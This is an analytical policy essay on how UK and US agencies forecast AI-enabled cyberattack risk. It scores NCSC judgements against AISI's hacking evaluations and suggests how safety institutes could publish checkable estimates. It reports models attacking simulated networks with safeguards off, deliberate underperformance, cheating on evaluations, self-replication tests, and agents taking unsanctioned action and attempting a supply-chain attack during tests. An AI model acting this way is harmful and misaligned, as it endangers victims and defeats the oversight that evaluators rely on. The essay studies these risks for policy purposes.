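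Fifteen months later, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* left out that assumption and warned that technical surprise was likely. The NCSC expected AI tools to reach more attackers and make known software flaws easier to exploit, but it judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely by 2027.

The two forecasts most worth arguing about, the warning about surprise and the judgement on automation, are not among the six key judgements at the front, so a minister who read only the first page would have missed them. Five of the six key judgements contain "almost certainly", and the other contains "highly likely".

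### What AI models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability much as METR measures their programming ability, by how long the tasks they complete would take a human expert. The main measure in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months.

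The difference between doubling every eight months and every 4.7 months becomes large over the two years that an NCSC assessment might cover. At the slower rate, the length of the tasks a model can manage doubles three times in 24 months, growing eightfold. At the faster rate, it doubles about 5.1 times, growing about 34-fold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, could manage tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Eightfold growth would bring that to about two hours, and 34-fold growth to about nine.

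AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were well above either trend. AISI could not measure how far above, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limited how much text the models could process on each task, so the results understate what they can do. METR's tests on ordinary software tasks imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months, which makes it less likely that the fast trend is a quirk of AISI's tests.

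AISI also tests models on ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. In spring 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, and another range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. These networks were small, and the model started with a foothold inside. They had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so an attack could succeed even if it was easy to detect.

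On 1 December AISI reported on a harder range, which it had designed in consultation with the NCSC. AISI had planted weaknesses in the earlier ranges for the models to find, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solution was $168 and that its fastest solution took 5 hours 18 minutes.

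AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Nobody was defending the network, so the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access.

### What attackers have done

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and approved a handful of important steps.

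Cheaper versions of this approach have since spread. On 3 November 2026, British officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models with software made for legal network testing, and they exploited only familiar weaknesses.

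The total number of incidents is a poor guide to what AI has changed. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that 337 incidents needed the NCSC's help in the year to August 2026, and that it rated 80 of them nationally significant. That count was 204 the year before and 89 the year before that. AI models improved throughout, while the count more than doubled and then fell by more than half. Victims do not report every attack, and one criminal group's good or bad year can change the total.

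### Scoring the judgements

The table gives one reading of how the main judgements have done so far.

| Judgement | NCSC's term | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **January 2024** | | |
| AI increases the number and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Still open |
| More advanced uses of AI appear before 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out |
| **May 2025** | | |
| AI helps attackers exploit known flaws by 2027 | Almost certain | Borne out |
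| AI-enabled tools reach a wider range of attackers | Highly likely | Borne out |
| In the near term, only highly capable states can use AI's full potential in advanced attacks | None given | Overtaken |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Still open |
| There is a technical surprise | Likely | Borne out |
| Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Still open |

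The forecast in the first row is still unresolved, although its two-year period has ended. Serious incidents rose for part of that time, but nobody has worked out how many would have happened without AI.

The judgement about capable states rested on the assumption that attackers would need their own investment, expertise and good training data. GPT-6.2 Astra, a commercial model, solved AISI's hardest range without the person running it providing any of these. The main obstacle for criminals is now getting hold of such a model without its safeguards. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thinks open models will probably have comparable abilities during 2027.

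The warning of technical surprise was good advice because it gave readers a reason not to rely too heavily on the rest of the assessment. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected its new range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". AISI spent five months building the range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. However, the warning was almost certain to be right, because AI progress over any two years will surprise someone.

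The judgement about critical systems may never be scored as right or wrong, because it applies only if defences lag or stay the same, and Britain is trying to improve them. The government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for flaws in important systems, and £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. If these projects work, critical systems might not become more vulnerable, but that would not make the analysts' judgement wrong.

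Much of the evidence for these scores comes from the NCSC itself, which sees attacks that others do not. The researchers who scored the Canadian forecasts used judges from outside the unit. The NCSC could do the same by letting a few cleared outsiders see its incident records.

### Was the automation judgement wrong?

It depends on what the analysts meant by "development", "advanced" and "fully automated", and they defined none of these.

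If development includes success in a laboratory, the event has arguably happened, because AISI's models attacked a fairly well-protected network from start to finish without human help. If it requires attackers to use the technique on a real organisation, the closest public case may be the one Anthropic reported in 2025, in which people still made the important decisions. The break-ins during Anthropic's own tests involved less human direction, but the analysts are unlikely to have meant a company's misconfigured test.

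"Advanced" is just as unclear. An attack might count as advanced because it has many steps, uses a previously unknown flaw, or gets past a good security team. The Last Ones meets only the first of these standards. "Fully automated" is unclear too, because a person who starts the program and picks the victim has contributed to the attack, even if the model does everything else.

The NCSC wrote in the next sentence that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", which suggests that its analysts were thinking of real attacks in which no skilled person was needed. On that reading I would leave the judgement open, though it looks much less safe than it did in May 2025. But "unlikely" on the British yardstick means about a 25 to 35 per cent chance, whereas "will need to" has no probability attached and sounds certain. A company director could easily have concluded that the NCSC had ruled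 out full automation.

Even a clear case next week would not prove that the analysts had judged badly, because events with a 30 per cent chance happen about three times in ten. If the NCSC made ten unrelated judgements of this kind, it would be more suspicious if none of the events happened than if three did, because the chance of none happening is only about 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰).

The deadline is also unclear. "To 2027" could mean until the start of that year, which is less than four weeks away, or until the end of it. Those dates are about 20 and 32 months after May 2025. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 19-fold in 20 months and 112-fold in 32. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore give very different answers.

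### The warnings of 2026

More recent official statements have been more urgent and harder to check against events. In April 2026 the UK government wrote to business leaders, telling them to prepare for AI capabilities "to rapidly increase over the next year", without specifying what would count as rapid. This was mainly a planning assumption, and a reasonable one.

On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). The agencies expect advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They write, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

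The statement does not specify what will happen in those months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took it to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become widely available within a year. It could also mean that the leading models would soon get much better, which they did. Satter (2026), in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*, called the statement "light on details" and said it mostly repeated standard security advice.

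The agencies were trying to persuade company boards to spend money, and a page of probabilities might have made the statement less persuasive. The statement may have worked well for that purpose, but its vagueness makes it even harder to score than most warnings. An agency can publish a short warning for boards and a separate estimate with terms that someone can check later.

The NCSC's newer judgements vary in precision. Its 2026 annual review calls it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. This is better than the automation judgement because it specifies the kind of attack and the target, but it leaves unclear whether the software must run an AI model during the attack or only have been written with one. In December the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could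 break into a proportion of British company networks, which is vaguer than the "serious possibility" that Kent disliked.

### Writing an estimate that can expire

The analysts could have made the automation judgement checkable with a few more lines. An invented version might read:

> It is unlikely (about 30 per cent) that by 31 December 2027 an attacker will use an AI system to break into an organisation with a working security team, and steal data or stop a service, with no person directing the system after choosing the target. Two outside experts will decide from the attack records whether a case meets this description. If the records are missing, the case does not count. This judgement expires after nine months, or earlier if AISI's estimated doubling time falls below six months or a model completes a cyber range with no planted route.

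The second and third sentences are resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the event happened. Victims often lack good records, so these rules would probably miss some real cases, and analysts should also count the cases they had to leave out. The last sentence requires the analysts to review the judgement before its deadline. They might repeat it unchanged, but readers would know that someone had checked it.

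An expiry rule would have mattered for this assessment. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the length of task that models could complete fell to 4.7 months in February 2026, nine months after the assessment came out. The NCSC published its next assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, that autumn, about 18 months after the previous one. At that doubling time, task length would grow about 14-fold between the two. In December the NCSC advised that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, which includes its own 2025 assessment, was probably out of date.

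A fixed date for revising the estimate is easier to manage, but it can come too late if progress speeds up. Triggers let analysts respond to sudden changes, provided the test behind them still works. AISI's hacking tasks became too easy to measure the best models, so a trigger based on them alone could fail just when officials needed it. Using both a fixed date and triggers takes little extra effort. Frequent small revisions may tire readers, but analysts can reduce that risk by reissuing only the judgements that have changed.

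### How long is a month?

The question of whether an AI agent will operate for a month on computers without their owners' permission before December 2028 needs the same treatment. An agent might work for 12 days, stop for three because its server is down, then continue as a copy elsewhere for another 20. Some judges would count that as one agent lasting 35 days, and others as two that fell short. A sensible rule might allow gaps of up to 48 hours and treat copies as the same agent if they share goals and records. This agent would fail under that rule because its three-day gap is too long.

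AISI's latest results are a reason to raise the sample estimate slightly above 45 per cent, because getting into other people's machines now looks easier than it did in the spring. They have little bearing on whether the agent could stay there. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, criminals could have something like GPT-6.2 Astra by about May 2027, some 19 months before the deadline. The estimate should therefore expire by May 2027, or earlier if an open-weight model solves Zero Energy before then.

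## What AI safety institutes use today

Britain's public estimates of AI-enabled cyberattack come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of an intelligence agency. The AI Security Institute (AISI) supplies many of the test results. It and its counterparts in other countries mostly publish measurements. These institutes often discuss scenarios, threat models and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), but public documents show little use of the four defence methods.

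| Method | Documented use by an institute | Work that only resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Net assessment | No public evidence | AISI's plan to study the balance between cyber attackers and defenders; the US institute's duty to assess international competition |
| RAND's scenarios, games and Delphi | AISI helped run tabletop exercises in three European countries | AISI's threat scenarios and expert interviews |
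| JASON reviews | No public evidence | AISI's attacks on AI companies' monitoring systems |
| Intelligence estimates | No public evidence | Joint risk assessments planned by a US taskforce |

Some of the gaps may be due to secrecy. AISI states that it cannot publish all its methods because the work is sensitive.

### How AISI decides what to test

*Our Research Agenda*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2025, is the fullest public account of the programme. For cyber risks, AISI works with the NCSC and other security bodies to identify how AI could help someone cause serious harm. It lists the abilities a model would need and considers how skilled a person would have to be to get the model to use them. It then builds tests for those abilities, and by May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests. Automated tests can miss what a determined attacker would get from a model, so teams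 of cyber and AI specialists also probe models by hand. AISI develops similar threat models for crime with the Home Office and the police.

Testers use these scenarios to decide what to measure, whereas a RAND scenario is used to test a plan. AISI also wants to break its models of crime into "load-bearing activities", a phrase that resembles the language of Dewar's assumption-based planning. AISI, however, uses it for the steps a criminal could not do without, rather than for assumptions in a government's plan.

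AISI assesses loss of control with fault trees and system-theoretic process analysis, both borrowed from engineering. The latter is used to find ways people could lose control of a system even when every part works as designed. AISI then drafts safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, to find where evidence is missing.

AISI has also consulted experts. In 2024 it paid the research group Epoch AI to explore why AI researchers disagreed about the automation of their own work, and in 2025 it published findings from interviews about what still prevents AI from doing most intellectual work. Interviews can reveal experts' reasons, but they lack Delphi's repeated rounds of anonymous feedback. AISI specialists took part in the large Delphi on AI risks in 2025, but other researchers ran it.

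The European tabletop exercises that AISI ran with RAND Europe and Mila are the clearest case of an institute using a defence method. They exposed gaps in governments' preparations that a capability evaluation would not have revealed.

### Trends without forecasts

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing, covering more than 30 models. The success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Models could also deliberately underperform when testers prompted them to, though AISI had no evidence at the time that models spontaneously underperformed or replicated themselves. Safeguards had improved, and experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round those of one model as those of another released six months earlier. AISI still found weaknesses in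 every system it tested.

AISI warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast" and that its tests leave out some factors that determine real-world impact. But AISI also said it was "plausible" that current trends would lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years. "Plausible" isn't on the British probability yardstick, so readers cannot tell whether AISI meant 10 per cent or 60 per cent.

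As of late October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* listed no second edition of the December report. A minister relying on that report would miss newer findings published separately, some of which change how its numbers should be read. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and found that giving agents more computing power changed both the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. That month it also estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

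### From a test result to a minister

Developers give Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to their models, often before release. AISI tests the models and tells the developers about dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It also briefs other parts of the British government, the US government and national security bodies, a practice it calls "state awareness". According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies until that report.

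On cyber risks, the NCSC can combine these results with what it knows about attackers and give ministers a judgement about likelihood. In spring 2026, for example, AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which probably helped prompt the government's April letter to business leaders about rapidly increasing AI capabilities. The government has not disclosed how officials described the risk to ministers or which other responses ministers considered, so outsiders cannot judge whether anyone weighed the evidence well.

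The route from AISI's findings to ministers is harder to trace for loss of control, because no British agency has published an assessment of that risk comparable to the NCSC's on cyberattack. The findings may reach ministers with a judgement of likelihood attached, but any such judgement has not been published.

### America's institute and the intelligence agencies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to lead unclassified evaluations of commercial AI, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and assesses the state of international competition.

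That last duty sounds like net assessment, and CAISI's tests of Chinese models would be useful evidence for such an assessment. But comparing test scores covers only a small part of what Marshall's office studied.

The word "demonstrable" could also be a problem. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds software flaws, but they may not be able to demonstrate a danger that depends on future models until it is close. The questions JASON's sponsor asked about AI in 2016 had a similar weakness.

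CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Its founding members in November 2024 included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members planned joint tests and joint national security risk assessments. The assessments could well estimate likelihood, since some members know a great deal about weapons and foreign governments, but there is no public example.

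The link with intelligence agencies grew closer in 2026. In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests in classified environments (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). CDO Magazine reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

In June, President Trump ordered a separate, classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the NSA's director decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order creates no licence requirement, and CAISI's parent department has only a consulting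 role. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by August the agency wanted access to every model.

One advantage of this arrangement is that the NSA studies both what models can do and what foreign hackers are attempting, so its analysts could combine the two more easily than a standards body could. However, outsiders may never see the results. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House in June about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing, and argued that published findings help other researchers.

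The halt was only partial at first. In July, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited it in a letter asking why other findings had disappeared. But by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. CAISI had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

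Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that American vetting has little influence on outcomes, and contrasts CAISI with AISI. The contrast in funding and standing is fair, though AISI also depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Reporting to the White House might give CAISI more influence, but it would make it harder to know whether an unwelcome result had been suppressed.

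*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a White House taskforce on AI. The director's office oversees National Intelligence Estimates, but there is no public sign that it has produced one on catastrophic AI risk.

### Institutes that test together

Ten governments, counting the European Commission as one, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members run the same tests and compare results to check their methods against one another.

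In a joint exercise published in July 2025, AI safety institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Singapore's institute led the tests for leaks and fraud, and AISI led those for cyberattacks. Testing in several languages helped the institutes check whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice in evaluation. Joint testing makes a measurement more trustworthy, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to use the ability being measured.

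Japan's institute published a guide to red-teaming in 2024. Testers who follow it work out what could go wrong with a system, then write attack scenarios to try on it. As at AISI, the scenarios are test instructions. Australia's newer institute agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and evaluation practice with AISI. There is no public evidence that the Japanese, Singaporean or Australian institute has produced a net assessment or an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is.

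### A law that asked for likelihoods

Outside the institutes, the US Congress required the Department of Homeland Security, under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, to assess the likelihood and consequences of catastrophic threats over the next 30 years. RAND wrote the assessment, which came out in October 2024 and covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

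Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike, and geologists can date past eruptions, but RAND had no comparable record for AI. It mainly described how AI could make other dangers worse, such as by helping someone create a pandemic virus, and how people might lose control of important systems. That was probably the honest answer in 2024, but it gave officials no way to compare AI with hazards whose likelihood had been estimated.

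The law calls for a new assessment every ten years, an interval better suited to slow-changing risks such as supervolcanoes than to AI. No successor has appeared, and the nearest thing to one is a report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his council of science and technology advisers.

### Europe asks the developers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than any institute's public work. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. For each, they write scenarios, work out how the model could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity of that harm. They may draw on expert panels and forecasts as well as tests. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to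 the EU's AI Office.

The defence methods were meant to do much of this, and companies that sign are officially required to do it. But the developers are assessing their own products, and SaferAI's models of cyberattack show how much work a serious attempt takes.

The code also lets developers give estimates in words, so two developers could disagree about what "unlikely" means as widely as Kent's board did about "serious possibility". The AI Office could prevent this with little effort by issuing its own table of terms and the probabilities they stand for, including very small ones.

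### What a test leaves out

A result from the trends report shows how an evaluation differs from a judgement of risk. AISI asked people without scientific training to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for people using leading AI models as for people with only the internet. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 34 per cent of the AI group would have, or between 24 and 47 per cent given AISI's margin of error.

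This is strong evidence about writing plans, but not about carrying them out. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those with only the internet. Even a similar trial with today's models would not show how many people want to make a virus, whether they could buy the materials, or how soon the police or a hospital would notice.

These unknowns can matter more than the measured effect. In the example, AI multiplies the number of feasible plans by 3.4. If officials do not know whether two or twenty people a year would try, their estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten even before they consider AI. Testing another thousand volunteers would make the 3.4 figure more precise but would not show how many people would try.

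Each defence method can supply part of what is missing. Intelligence analysts can judge who wants to cause harm, and net assessors can compare attackers' progress with defenders'. Games can show whether officials would respond in time. AISI knows about the gap, since its agenda includes frameworks for turning test results into evidence for risk assessments. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether those frameworks work, because AISI has published far more about the tests than about the frameworks.

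### Should institutes make estimates?

There are good reasons to limit institutes to measurement. Test results are hard to dismiss as opinion because other people can repeat a test and show if it was wrong. An institute that announced a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would spend much of its time defending the figure, and a sceptical government might stop listening to its measurements too. Companies might become less willing to give it access voluntarily. CAISI's troubles in 2026 show how vulnerable a small institute can be even when it doesn't publish such figures.

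Expertise in testing whether a model can find software flaws also gives a scientist no special knowledge of what a criminal group plans to do next year. Measurement is already hard because models cheat on tests and the most difficult tasks become too easy within months.

Officials who receive only measurements still have to decide what the measurements mean, and most know less about AI than the people who ran the tests. Telling them that a report is not a forecast will not stop them from using it as one. The institutes also see evidence that hardly anyone else sees, such as how unreleased models behave. If the institutes never write down what they expect, nobody can learn from their mistaken predictions.

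The best arrangement probably differs by risk. For misuse, Britain sensibly has AISI measure the models and the NCSC, which knows about attackers, make the judgement. They could publish together more often so that readers can tell measurements from judgements. For biological weapons, another part of the intelligence community could do what the NCSC does for cyberattack.

Loss of control is different because much of what an analyst would need to judge is the model's own behaviour. No intelligence agency has decades of experience judging that, and AISI's staff are as well placed to do it as anyone in government. They could begin with private estimates of whether particular events will happen within a year, have outsiders score them, and publish estimates of larger risks only if the record is good. A team separate from the testers should write these estimates, so that the testers have no reason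 to produce results that fit their own earlier forecasts.

### Sixty per cent of what?

An institute that made such estimates could start with whether, before December 2028, an AI agent will run for a month on computers without their owners' permission. AISI has direct experience of part of this problem. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. It later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The sample estimate listed criminals and developers as people who might cause this, and it should now add testers.

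AISI's 60 per cent success rate on self-replication is harder to interpret because two different kinds of model could produce it. One always completes the same six steps out of ten and always fails the other four, so it can never get through all ten. The other has a 60 per cent chance at every step. It would get through all ten on a single run only about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰), but it would almost certainly succeed in the end if it could retry each failed step without anyone noticing.

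The average is therefore less useful than the weakest step and the number of attempts an agent gets. In 2025 one weak step was passing the identity checks needed to rent computers. An agent can skip that step if a criminal supplies hijacked machines, and AISI cannot tell from its tests how many criminals will do so. The NCSC can judge that better, so AISI and the NCSC would need to write this estimate together.
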